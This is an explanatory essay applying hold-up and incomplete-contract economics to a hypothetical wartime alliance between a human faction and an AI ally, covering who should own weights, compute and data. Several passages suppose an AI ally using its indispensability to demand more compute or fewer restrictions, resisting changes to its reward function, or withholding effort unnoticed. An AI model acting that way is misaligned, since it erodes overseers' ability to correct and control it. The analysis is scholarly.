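# Hold-up and residual control over AI weights, compute and data after a wartime alliance

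## What is a hold-up, and how could one arise in an alliance with an AI system?

In economics, a hold-up occurs when one party uses its partner's sunk investment in their relationship to demand better terms than the two sides agreed or expected. A supplier that refits a factory for a single customer runs this risk, because the customer can demand a lower price once the money is spent. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to explain why some firms buy their suppliers when a contract might have been enough. The same reasoning applies to an alliance between a human group at war and an AI system it does not fully trust.

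Suppose two human rivals are so evenly matched that neither can win alone. One of them enlists an advanced AI system, giving it data, access to networks and compute (the chips, data centres and power on which a model trains and runs) in return for help with planning, intelligence and software. With that help, it wins. The winner now depends on a system it cannot quickly replace, and the system depends on machines and data that the winner could cut off. Either may now want to change the terms of the alliance.

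Nobody appears to have published work applying hold-up theory to a wartime alliance with an AI system. The theory comes from the study of firms, so applying it here is inference.

### The parties and what they sink

The scenario has three parties. The faction is the state, coalition or group that enlists the AI system and wins. The AI ally is the system itself, whose aims may differ from the faction's. The developer or host is the company or agency that trained the system or runs the machines it needs. The developer and the AI ally may want the same things and bargain as a single party. If the developer sides with the faction instead, the AI ally has little to withhold except its own cooperation.

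By the end of the war, the faction, the developer and the AI system have each put something into the alliance that they cannot get back. The faction has rebuilt its command systems around one model, retrained its officers and let older systems lapse. The developer has tuned a version of the model to one army's data, and perhaps lost customers who wanted nothing to do with the war. The AI system's investment is harder to identify. It may have spent effort learning the faction's procedures, revealed what it can do, or accepted monitoring that it would have refused from a stranger. It has also helped to defeat the other party that might have wanted its services. Economists call such spending or effort a relationship-specific investment, because it is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it.

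Real contracts have gaps, so they may not protect all of it. An incomplete contract does not say, in an enforceable way, what happens in every contingency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave gaps because they cannot imagine every event, because drafting costs money, or because no court could verify what happened. They leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. A wartime agreement with an AI developer would probably have gaps for all these reasons. It might promise support "until the end of hostilities" but not say who keeps the tuned weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with access can copy as a file.

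When a contract does not cover a decision, someone still has to make it. In his Nobel lecture, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the economist Oliver Hart recalls how he and Sanford Grossman came to see the question of who decides as central. He defines residual control rights as the rights to decide how an asset is used where the contract does not specify it, and the asset's owner as whoever holds those rights. In the scenario, these rights would determine whether the developer may retrain the model after the war, or whether the faction may use it against its own population.

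An AI ally's interests can conflict with those of its human partners even though its designers chose its goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers specify goals about as imperfectly as lawyers draft contracts. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing program for points, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. When the stated reward differs from what the human intended, the system and the human each act to do well by their own measure, even at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic", and reserve "strongly strategic" for ones that might rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people. A weakly strategic system is enough for a conflict of interest, but for a sustained hold-up the AI ally must also recognise its leverage and be able to withhold something.

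### A system that costs 100

Suppose the developer can build a battlefield planning system for the faction at a cost of 100. The system is worth 120 inside the alliance, but only 30 outside it, where it would be stripped down and sold for civilian logistics. Building it makes sense because 120 exceeds 100. The two sides agree on a price of 110, so each gains 10.

Once the system exists, the 100 spent on it cannot be recovered. The parties can now bargain over the difference between the system's value within the alliance, 120, and its value outside it, 30. This 90 is the quasi-rent, the part of an investment's value that would be lost if the relationship ended. The faction refuses to pay 110 and offers 31. The developer accepts because its fallback, what it gets if bargaining fails and the partners separate, is 30. This leaves it 69 short of its costs.

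Even if the two sides split the quasi-rent equally, the developer receives 30 + 45 = 75 and still loses 25. To break even, it needs 70 of the 90, or about 78%. A developer that expects less will not build the system, even though building it would leave the two sides 20 better off in total.

AI systems can follow this logic and act on it more strictly than people do. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play buyer and seller in a one-off trade, each with instructions to maximise profit. The seller could spend $8,000 adapting a unit, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but not its value to anyone else. With no contract, the buyer named a price after the seller had decided whether to adapt the unit, and no seller adapted it. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe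 and Patrick Schmitz, human sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs under the same conditions.

One contract gave the buyer the right to buy at $15,000 but left it free to ignore that price and make its own offer. In theory such a contract protects nobody, yet it raised investment to 67.2% among the human pairs, while investment among the AI agents stayed at zero. The only contract that worked for the AI agents ruled out renegotiation, and under it every seller adapted. Removing the instruction to maximise profit hardly changed this. When Yao and colleagues let the seller set the price, every seller adapted without any contract, so investment depended on who expected to set the final price.

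These were short commercial games between strangers who would not deal with each other again, so they are weak evidence about an ally of several years. They do give a reason to doubt that a promise either side can reopen would reassure an AI ally as it seems to reassure people.

### Williamson: many partners before, one partner after

The American economist Oliver Williamson developed a detailed account of how hold-up arises between partners. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009), he traces this account to Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why a firm makes some things itself and buys others.

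The account assumes that people try to act rationally but cannot foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. Most gaps do no harm. According to Williamson (2009), in *Transaction cost economics*, an overview for students, people usually keep their word in routine matters, and a few go beyond it. The danger comes from large, unplanned disturbances, which raise the stakes and lead partners to calculate their own advantage. One of them may then follow the letter of the agreement but not its spirit, which Williamson calls opportunism. Victory in a war would be among the largest disturbances an alliance could face.

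Opportunism would matter little if the injured partner could walk away, as it can at the start of the alliance. Several developers may compete for the faction's business, and a capable AI system may have more than one potential partner. After two years of fighting, the faction's staff, data and software are adapted to one model, which is itself adapted to the faction's army. Williamson calls this change the Fundamental Transformation, in which competition among many bidders gives way to dealing between a few parties who still depend on each other when the contract comes up for renewal.

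Asset specificity locks the parties in. It is the degree to which an asset loses value when its owner uses it elsewhere. Williamson lists six forms, but the AI examples in the table are not his.

| Form | What ties the asset to one partner | Possible example in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Its design fits one use | Weights tuned to one army's sensors and message formats |
| Human | Skills and habits fit one partner | Officers who have learned when one model's advice needs checking |
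| Site | It sits beside the partner's assets and is costly to move | A data centre inside a military base, on the base's own power supply |
| Dedicated | Nobody else would buy the extra capacity | Chips bought to meet one faction's wartime demand |
| Brand name | A reputation depends on the partnership | A developer that neutral customers now avoid as the faction's supplier |
| Temporal | The service is worth little if it comes late | Air-defence support that is useless after an hour's delay |

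Some of this specificity is obvious when the contract is signed, but some grows while the contract runs. Williamson gives learning on the job as an example. An army that begins with a limited trial could become dependent on a model without ever having decided to.

Specificity also depends partly on design. A buyer can ask for a more general product, which is more flexible but performs somewhat worse. The faction might, for example, insist on interfaces that any model could use. In peacetime, that protection would be worth a small loss of performance. But in a war between equals, a slightly worse system could mean defeat, so the faction has more reason to make the specialized investments that expose it to hold-up later.

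Farsighted partners anticipate some of this risk. A supplier with no protection charges more to cover it, which gives the buyer a reason to offer safeguards such as penalties, disclosure rules or arbitration. If those fail, one partner can buy the other, which Williamson treats as a last resort because bureaucracy has its own inefficiencies. He counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006 and described them as broadly supportive. However, these tests usually concern commercial contracts between partners who can turn to a court and have not just won a war.

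### The printing press

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the best-known account of hold-up as a fight over quasi-rents. In its example, a printer installs a press and leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and installing it works out to another $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. The press would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere. The quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day.

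The publisher cannot take all of it, because a second publisher would pay $3,500 to use the press where it stands. If the first publisher offers much less than that, the printer will switch, so only $2,000 is at risk. Rival buyers protect an investor in this way even if they never buy anything. In the earlier example, a second faction willing to pay 80 for the planning system would reduce the amount at risk from 90 to 40.

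Klein and colleagues distinguish hold-up from ordinary monopoly. Even if many printers compete for a job, the winner is exposed to hold-up once the press is in place. An open tender among five AI developers would therefore protect a faction from monopoly but not from hold-up.

They also explain why a clear contract and a working court may not prevent a hold-up. A printer who threatens to withdraw the press may be breaking the law, but a newspaper cannot wait for a court to rule. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can tolerate delay, generally do not. A faction with troops in the field cannot wait for a court either.

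### Haggling afterwards or holding back beforehand

Grossman, Hart and John Moore later built a formal theory around residual control, now known as the property-rights theory. The loss arises in a different place in this theory than in Williamson's. Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, therefore calls it "just plain wrong" to read the theory as a mathematical version of Williamson's, as readers often do.

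In Williamson's account, the damage comes after the investment, when the partners haggle over the quasi-rent. Each side gains from haggling, but it wastes time and money. In the property-rights theory, the partners bargain efficiently once the investment exists, but the damage is already done because each foresaw having to share the gains and invested too little or in the wrong thing. Hart's example is a power station that locates midway between several coal mines to avoid depending on a neighbouring one, and so always pays more for transport.

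On Williamson's account, the developer builds the planning system, and after the war the two sides quarrel for months while it stands idle and loses some of its value of 120. On the property-rights account, there may be no quarrel, but the developer expects to split the quasi-rent equally and so builds a plainer, less exposed system. This system costs 40 and is worth 50 inside the alliance and 45 outside. The developer receives 45 plus half the quasi-rent of 5, or 47.5, for a profit of 7.5, whereas it would have lost 25 on the better system. The postwar settlement is smooth, but the alliance has created a surplus of 10 instead of 20, which means less fighting power during the war.

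A second difference concerns which investments matter. Haggling can break out over any investment specific to the relationship, even a data centre that the contract described in full detail. The property-rights theory depends on investments that no contract can specify, because the parties could otherwise agree on them in advance and pay for them up front. A contract can easily specify hours of compute, but not how carefully an AI ally learns an army's habits or how candidly officers correct it.

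The two theories overlap somewhat. Klein and colleagues had already observed that people who fear a hold-up keep standby facilities and make fewer specific investments, which is a loss of the second kind. Gibbons describes his versions of the theories as simplified stick figures. But the theories still differ in what would count as evidence against them, since a peaceful division of assets after the war would weaken the haggling account but not the other.

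Writers on AI have begun to borrow the property-rights theory. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a user, an AI agent provider and an online platform that can block automated use of the user's account. If the platform may refuse at will, the user and the provider foresee that it can later take part of their gains, so they invest less. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to specialist AI firms that reach their customers through someone else's general-purpose system, whose owner can change the ranking rules or launch a competing feature. Both papers concern commerce, but the three-sided relationship in Zhang and Xu resembles the one between faction, AI ally and host. Showing how ownership changes each side's share, and therefore its incentive to invest, requires a separate model.

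### Either side can do it, and honestly

The developer can also hold up the faction. Suppose the faction spends 8 on rewriting procedures around the planning system. At the agreed price of 110 it expects to gain 120 − 110 − 8 = 2. Just before delivery the developer demands 119. With no other source, the faction loses 7 if it pays and 8 if it refuses, so it pays. In the printing example, the printer can likewise allege breakdowns and raise the rent on a publisher with a deadline. The partner with the better fallback at that moment has the upper hand, and Gibbons expects that a cure for one exposure will typically create another. In the most famous case in this literature, General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body worried about hold-ups in both directions.

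A hold-up doesn't require anyone to lie. Williamson obscured this by defining opportunism elsewhere as "self-interest seeking with guile". Benjamin Klein, who co-wrote the 1978 article, objects to that definition. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, he argues that a hold-up occurs when events move outside what the contract covers and a partner's concern for its reputation is too weak to stop it from taking advantage. Partners may sign knowing this could happen.

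The distinction matters in an alliance with an AI system because tests for deception would not reveal how the system will bargain when it has the advantage. An AI ally could answer every question truthfully and keep every promise, then ask for more compute or fewer restrictions as a condition of continuing to help once the faction can no longer do without it. A developer could also seek better terms without lying or breaking a promise, as could a victorious faction whose agreement does not cover the peace.

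## How does owning an asset change bargaining and investment?

If a wartime agreement does not cover the peace, whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it after the war. Property-rights theory explains how that right affects the bargaining, and how expecting to bargain affects what each side invests during the war.

Williamson, Klein and others had explained why separate firms exploit each other's sunk investments, and had offered merger as a remedy for this hold-up. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) asked why a merger would help, which the earlier accounts had left unexplained. An owner who sells a business and stays on to manage it is as self-interested as before. And if mergers always reduced opportunism, nothing would seem to limit the size of a firm.

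They argue that a merger has a drawback as well as a benefit because it moves residual control rights from one side to the other. Suppose a publisher wants a second print run that its contract with a printer does not mention. The owner of the press decides whether to do it and can charge for agreeing. If the publisher buys the press, it avoids that charge. Hart illustrates the drawback with a power station that buys a coal mine. The mine's manager, now an employee, needs permission to try a better way of running it and expects the new owner to take some of the gain, so she has less reason to look for improvements. The owner cannot credibly promise to interfere only when that would be useful, because residual rights cover the decisions that nobody could list in advance.

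Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. This gives the owner power over people, because workers who need a machine to be productive have a reason to please whoever can lock them out. An AI system that needs chips to run is in a similar position. Hart and Moore also assume that everyone respects the agreed ownership and that no one transfers assets secretly. That is a safer assumption for a yacht or a coal mine than for weights, which a thief can copy.

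### From ownership to effort

Both models follow the same order. The parties first agree who will own the assets, with a payment between them if needed. Each then invests at its own expense, in effort or learning that no contract could specify. Once it is clear what has to be done, they bargain over it, then produce and share the proceeds. When they bargain, each can see how much the other has invested, although neither could prove it to a court. Because neither has private information and bargaining costs nothing, they always reach an efficient deal.

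Ownership still matters because it determines each side's fallback. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides split the remaining gain evenly:

What a party receives = its own fallback + ½ × (joint value − both fallbacks)

Suppose one more unit of effort adds 10 to the joint value and 6 to the investor's fallback, which is what it would get if the partners separated. The investor receives 6 + ½ × (10 − 6) = 8 and the partner gets the other 2. Because the investor bears the whole cost, it stops once another unit of effort would cost more than 8, even though the alliance would gain 10. The investor's 8 is half the gain in joint value (5) plus half the gain in its fallback (3), so the fallback affects how much it invests even if the partners never separate.

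Hart and Moore prove that this underinvestment occurs under every form of ownership, provided that the marginal return on investment doesn't fall as the investor gains access to more partners and assets. Changing the owner can shift the shortfall from one party to another or reduce it, but can't eliminate it. Grossman and Hart expect their results to hold for many other ways of dividing the gain. However, the bargaining rule will matter more once a victory has changed what each party would get without a deal.

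Grossman and Hart show that a contract specifying the later decisions about the assets would remove the shortfall in investment, even if it did not specify the investments themselves, and that ownership would then make no difference.

### A faction and an AI ally with one set of assets

This example applies the theory to the wartime scenario, using invented figures. The faction and the AI ally use the same tuned weights, the machines that run them and the operational data. One of them owns all three. If the AI ally is the owner, a developer that sides with it might hold the assets on its behalf.

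The faction puts effort x into retraining officers and reorganising its staff, which adds 10x to the value of the alliance. If the alliance breaks up, that effort is worth 6x to the faction with the assets and 2x without them. The AI ally puts effort y into learning the faction's procedures and problems, which adds 20y to the value of the alliance. After a breakup, that effort is worth 12y to the AI ally with the assets and 4y without them. The efforts cost x²/2 and y²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. At an effort level of 8, a small increase costs about 8 per unit.

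If the faction owns the assets, each extra unit of its effort brings it 6 + ½ × (10 − 6) = 8, so it chooses x = 8. The AI ally receives 4 + ½ × (20 − 4) = 12 per unit of its own effort and chooses y = 12. If the AI ally owns the assets, the faction receives 2 + ½ × (10 − 2) = 6 per unit and the AI ally receives 12 + ½ × (20 − 12) = 16, so they choose x = 6 and y = 16. Ideally, each would add effort until the cost of another unit equaled its full value to the alliance, which gives x = 10 and y = 20.

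| | Faction owns | AI ally owns | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction's effort, x | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| AI ally's effort, y | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Joint value, 10x + 20y | 320 | 380 | 500 |
| Total cost of effort | 104 | 146 | 250 |
| Net value | 216 | 234 | 250 |
| Faction's share of net value | 128 | 82 | – |
| AI ally's share of net value | 88 | 152 | – |

On efficiency alone, the AI ally is therefore the better owner. But the model counts no harm to outsiders, so the figure of 234 leaves out the civilians, neighbouring states and others who would suffer if the AI ally used the assets badly. The model also gives gains to the AI ally the same weight as gains to the faction. Someone who cared only about the faction would compare 128 with 82 and reach the opposite conclusion.

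This result depends on the AI ally's effort being worth twice as much as the faction's. If the figures were the same for both sides, the two forms of ownership would do equally well. In general, the assets should go to the party whose hard-to-specify effort matters more.

In the theory, the parties settle on the efficient owner even when one of them would rather keep the assets. The faction loses 46 by giving them up and the AI ally gains 64, so a payment of 55 at the outset would leave both better off. But an AI ally may have nothing to pay with. Hart discusses this problem for a manager who cannot afford to buy out an investor. The AI ally could offer to pay after the war, but the faction would have to rely on a promise from the party that controls the assets.

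Hart's work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons shows how an owner's extra effort can harm others. Prison contractors' agreements with government cover food, health care and much else, but leave gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff. A contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards, and has too strong an incentive to seek such savings. It also has a stronger incentive to find useful improvements. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak, and that private provision does not make sense for the army or the police. The example above assumes that all effort is useful, but an AI ally that owned the assets might put its additional effort into work that raised its own returns and made the system more dangerous to others.

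### Who should own which asset

Hart and Moore introduce their wider results with an example about a luxury yacht. A chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100. The meals would be worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. The yacht also needs a skipper, but skippers are easy to replace.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which does not cover the cost, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with the tycoon alone, receives 120 and learns the cuisine. Ownership by the chef would work equally well. If the skipper can also spend 100 to add another 240, by learning the history of the local islands, then both invest only when the tycoon owns the yacht. The tycoon should own it despite investing nothing, because nobody can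 earn anything from the yacht without the tycoon.

Hart and Moore call such a party indispensable and show that it should own the asset. Two changes to the example of the faction and the AI ally illustrate why. In the first, the faction could get no use from the assets without the AI ally's cooperation. The faction's fallback would then be 2x whether or not it owned them, so it would choose x = 6 in either case. Faction ownership would yield 210, compared with 234 if the AI ally owned the assets.

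Suppose instead that the AI ally could not use the assets without the faction, perhaps because the faction's power stations supply the data centres. The AI ally's fallback then stays at 4y and its effort at 12, whoever owns the assets. Faction ownership yields 216 and AI ownership 210, so the faction should own the assets, even though the AI ally's effort is still worth twice as much as the faction's.

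If each party is indispensable to the other, the total is 210 under either owner, so it makes no difference who owns the asset. Hart similarly argues that the coal mine is hardly worth buying if its manager is irreplaceable, because the manager can then demand a huge rise in salary. A faction that took possession of every data centre would gain little bargaining power if only the AI ally could make them useful.

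Hart and Moore show that when two assets are worthless apart, such as a lock and its key, one party should control both. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper its hull, anyone who wanted to use the yacht would have to satisfy both. Weights and compute can be complementary in this way. Suppose the AI ally's side holds the weights, the faction holds the machines, and neither can find a substitute. If they separate, neither has a working system, so their fallbacks drop to 2x and 4y. They choose x = 6 and y = 12, for a total of 210, which is less than if either side held everything.

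This result is uncomfortable because splitting weights from compute seems like a natural way for two wary partners to protect themselves. The loss is smaller if either side can replace what it lacks, such as by renting other machines. The model also leaves out the split's value as a check on misuse, which may justify some of the lost effort.

Joint ownership in which each party has a veto creates the same problem. Neither can use the assets alone, so the total is again 210. Hart and Moore conclude that at most one party should have a veto over an asset. Assigning ownership by coin toss after the investments would do better, since each side would have an even chance of the higher fallback. In the example, x would be 7, y would be 14 and the total would be 227.5.

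Hart and Moore also argue against giving control to an outsider, because the outsider would take a share of the gains and weaken the incentives of those who invest. In their example, two partners need the same asset, and the partners and one outsider control it by majority vote. Each partner keeps two thirds of the extra value it creates, compared with three quarters if a coin toss decides the owner. But their outsider bargains for itself, and a custodian with fixed duties and no right to demand payment would not take a share in the same way.

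All these results assume that an investment improves the investor's own abilities. Hart and Moore acknowledge that joint ownership may be better when the investment goes into the asset itself. If two people build something to sell and one of them owns it, the other has no reason to work on it.

AI systems make this distinction harder to draw. A chef who leaves the yacht keeps the skill of cooking, but what an AI system has learned may be stored in weights or records that somebody else owns. If the faction can run those weights and get the same performance whether or not the system cooperates, the system is just an asset, and its developer is the party with something to bargain over. If the system can withhold effort, or perform worse without the faction noticing, it has something closer to a human skill. Whether the veto result applies to a wartime alliance depends partly on which of these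 is true.

### Could a clever contract replace ownership?

The theory must explain why the partners cannot simply write a better contract. Economists usually answer that nobody can describe every future event in advance. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, object that this answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. To decide how much to invest, the partners must be able to work out their expected payoffs. If so, they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

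The difficulty is getting both sides to tell the truth about facts that no court can check. Hart explains one solution with the mine and the power station, and it works the same way for a developer that supplies a service to the faction. Suppose both sides know the service costs 60. Under the contract, the developer must state its cost, and it claims 80. The faction may accept that figure or challenge it by naming a lower one, and it names 60.

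The developer must now pay a large fine to a third party and say whether it will supply the service at 70, halfway between the two figures. A developer with costs of 80 would refuse. This developer accepts because it still makes 10, which reveals that it lied, and the faction then collects the fine. If the developer had refused, the faction would have paid a fine for a false challenge. Because both sides can foresee this, the developer tells the truth at the start and nobody pays a fine. The contract can then set a payment that rewards the developer for cutting its costs exactly as ownership would have.

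Maskin and Tirole's companion article, *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature* (1999), proposes a simpler scheme that starts from joint ownership. After both partners have invested, a random draw gives one of them the right to sell its half to the other, at a price set in advance so that selling is profitable only if the other has invested too little. The buyer must also pay a tax to the public. Both partners invest fully to avoid being made to buy, and joint ownership under this scheme is better than ownership by either partner alone.

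Without the tax, each partner keeps three quarters of the extra value it creates, the same as with a coin toss for ownership. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a sole owner keeps all of the extra value it creates, and its partner keeps half of the extra value the partner creates. They accept that straightforward ownership is more common than such contracts, but object that the property-rights models do not explain why.

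Hart and Moore responded to the objection with a formal model in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999). As Hart summarises that line of work, ownership matters again if neither partner minds risk, no third party can collect fines, and the partners can always renegotiate after any procedure ends. He admits he is uncomfortable with such strong assumptions. Maskin and Tirole show that even when renegotiation is possible, their result still holds in the usual models if the partners are slightly averse to risk.

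Hart finds the evidence from practice more persuasive. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published, he knew of no real contract that used such a mechanism. He reports simpler contracts that shift control when circumstances change. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capitalists often gain control of a start-up's board if its earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and give up most of their control rights if it does very well. But these contracts depend on figures that an accountant can verify.

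Hart concludes that people are not fully rational. He and Moore later developed a theory in which a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. Someone who feels short-changed meets the contract's terms but puts in less than full effort, which Hart and Moore call shading.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this with students acting as buyers and sellers. The good was worth 20 to the buyer and usually cost the seller 10 to supply, but occasionally 16. The buyer could either fix a price of about 10, losing the trade whenever the cost was high, or leave the price open and later choose one of up to 16. Many sellers with an open price shaded when the buyer chose a low one, even though shading cost them money. Sellers with a fixed price rarely shaded, even though that price left them almost no profit. Buyers often chose the fixed price and earned more with it, whereas the open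 price would have been better for them if sellers had been purely selfish and so never shaded.

This reply to Maskin and Tirole is about people, and AI agents may be closer to the calculating partners that Maskin and Tirole's mechanism requires. When the buyer set the price, Yao and colleagues' language models invested only under a contract that ruled out renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole's result is also strongest when renegotiation is ruled out.

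Clever contracts might therefore suit an AI ally better than they have suited firms, but enforcing them would be difficult. Somebody has to hold the fines and refuse to reopen the deal, and after a decisive victory the only body able to do so may answer to the faction. If no independent enforcer survives the war, physical control of the assets is likely to matter more than the contract.

### What happens in laboratory experiments

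Records from real firms are a poor test of the theory because firms choose their own ownership arrangements, and different kinds of firms may choose differently. In a laboratory, the researcher can set those arrangements and count the investments.

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, ran a hold-up game with business and economics students in Stockholm. A seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor, then about 8 US dollars, to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and the seller could accept or reject. If the seller rejected, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost the 60 kronor. If both players are selfish, the seller should never invest, because the buyer would offer next to nothing and the seller would accept it. Each student played once, with an anonymous partner.

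| | No messages | Seller could write | Buyer could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller (kronor) | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
| Average profit of investing sellers (kronor) | −12.86 | −6.43 | 8.75 |

Even without messages, about a third of the sellers invested. The most common offer to them was 80, which repaid their investment of 60 and split the profit equally. Investors still lost money on average, so hold-up occurred. Messages from sellers, usually threats to reject a low offer, raised investment, and the increase was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The increase with buyers' messages was less certain (p = 0.125), but investors made a profit on average only in that treatment.

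Buyers kept their promises, but sellers seldom carried out their threats. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest that a sense of fairness strengthens a promise to share but weakens a threat to punish, because carrying out the threat makes the two sides' payoffs more unequal. *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson 2004) reports a related experiment in which the parties bargained by making demands. Without communication, investment was low and the two sides often failed to coordinate.

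Better fallbacks do not entirely remove the hold-up problem. Under one bargaining rule, a partner with a good enough offer elsewhere receives only the value of that offer. The investor keeps the rest, so it should invest the efficient amount. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) reports a test of this prediction in which investment still fell short of that amount.

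None of these experiments varied who owned the asset. Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt (2008) did in *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights*, and their result contradicts Hart and Moore's view of joint ownership. In the design described in their 2005 working paper, students in Munich played in pairs, A and B. B chose an investment from 1 to 10, then A saw B's choice and chose an investment from the same range. Each unit cost the investor 12 and added 22 to the joint revenue, so if both invested 10, they would make 200 between them after costs.

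Under joint ownership, the two players split the revenue equally, so an investor got back only 11 for every 12 spent. Two selfish players would therefore each invest the minimum of 1, and together they would make 20. Under sole ownership, the owner kept all the revenue and paid the other player a fixed wage. A selfish owner would invest 10 and a selfish employee 1, and together they would make 110, so sole ownership should have been much better.

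Ownership affected investment, as the theory predicts, but joint ownership, which the theory ranks last, led to the most efficient investment. A large majority of pairs ended up with joint ownership, whether they started with it or with A owning the whole firm. In the second case, A had to give half the firm away.

Fehr and colleagues attribute the result to a mixture of selfish and fair-minded players. Generosity may have helped most under joint ownership because it required a smaller sacrifice there. A joint owner who invested one more unit lost 1 and gave the partner 11, while an employee on a fixed wage lost 12 and gave the owner 22. A little goodwill, or the hope of goodwill in return, was enough to support investment among joint owners but not among employees.

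The Munich finding on joint ownership is hard to extend to an AI ally. Without a contract, Hoppe and Schmitz's human sellers often invested, but Yao and colleagues' AI sellers never did. An ally that behaved like those AI sellers would not support joint ownership as the Munich students did. The faction's leaders might behave more like the students, but they would have far more at stake and would not fully trust their partner.

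### Giving an AI system "property rights" through its reward

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI by focusing on the owner's profit rather than the owner's control of the asset. An owner receives the profit from decisions about an asset, so property rights amount to a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Giving an AI system property rights could then mean rewarding it for the wider results of the activity in which it takes part.

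Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that labels photographs on a social network. A designer who rewards it only for accurate labels will miss other things that matter, such as how insulting it was when Google's software mislabelled pictures of Black people. The designer could also reward it for network size, advertising revenue, staff retention and avoiding bad publicity, because an offensive label would probably hurt the company on each of these measures. Economists sometimes advise "selling the firm to the agent" when the agent's decisions matter most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function, a full account of what people value. They acknowledge that this is already the central difficulty in AI alignment.

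Their proposal changes the system's goals, whereas giving it control of the weights and machines improves only what it can get if bargaining fails. In the example of the faction and the AI ally, a system that cared only about the alliance's total net value would choose y = 20 without owning anything. It would have no reason to demand a share, so the faction would keep the full return on its own effort and choose x = 10. Together, these choices would give the alliance the ideal total of 250.

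Hart and Moore similarly distinguish control over an asset from a claim on the profit it earns. The two often go together, but they don't have to. For example, a developer could reward an AI system for the success of the whole alliance while humans keep control of every off switch.

The faction does not fully trust its ally, so it cannot be sure that training produced the intended goal. Wherever the system's goals still differ from the faction's, the two have something to bargain over, and their fallbacks matter again.

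Close supervision has its own drawback. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates the formal right to decide from the practical ability to do so. If a supervisor has both the right to overrule an agent and enough information to use it, the agent has less reason to learn about the problem, because its conclusions may not affect the decision. The supervisor could encourage the agent to learn more by staying uninformed, but that would be dangerous for a faction that needs to catch its ally's mistakes.

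A strongly strategic system might also resist any change to its reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that humans might have to compensate it by making the new goal attractive under the old one. The original reward would then set the terms for any later renegotiation, as an initial contract does, and the system would have a reason to make the change harder. A developer that expects to retrain its system after the war would need to plan for that when choosing the wartime reward.

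## Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

The best-known example of a hold-up comes from the American car industry of the 1920s. In the standard account, the car-body maker Fisher Body exploited a long supply contract with General Motors (GM) until GM bought the whole company in 1926 to stop this. Klein, Crawford and Alchian told the story in their 1978 article, and Williamson and Hart discussed it in their books. Langlois (2018) recounts in *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* that at least five papers attacked both the history and the theory in 2000. Coase, who wrote one of them, thought that contracts usually deal with the risk of hold-up well enough without a merger.

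Much of the evidence comes from an antitrust case that the US government brought in 1949 over DuPont's purchase of GM shares. The lawyers collected letters, minutes and sworn testimony, so economists can compare the theory with what the parties wrote at the time.

### What both sides accept

In 1919 only about 10% of new American cars had closed bodies. Fisher Body, run by six brothers, was the leading maker and supplied Ford, Cadillac, Hudson and others. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland 2000) uses the trial records to show how badly GM wanted the brothers themselves. GM's president, William Durant, tried at least twice to hire four of them, but they preferred to stay together in the family firm. Ford then placed its largest order yet for closed bodies, and a group of Cleveland financiers offered to set the brothers up in a new $10 million company. GM outbid the financiers,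 paying $27.6 million for newly issued shares that gave it 60% of Fisher Body.

The two companies also signed a ten-year supply contract in which GM promised to buy substantially all its bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6%. "Cost" meant variable costs such as labour, and the 17.6% was presumably meant to cover Fisher's spending on plant and overheads. Fisher could sell to other car makers, but could not charge GM more than it charged them for similar bodies. The contract had no terms on where Fisher should put new plants or who should pay for them.

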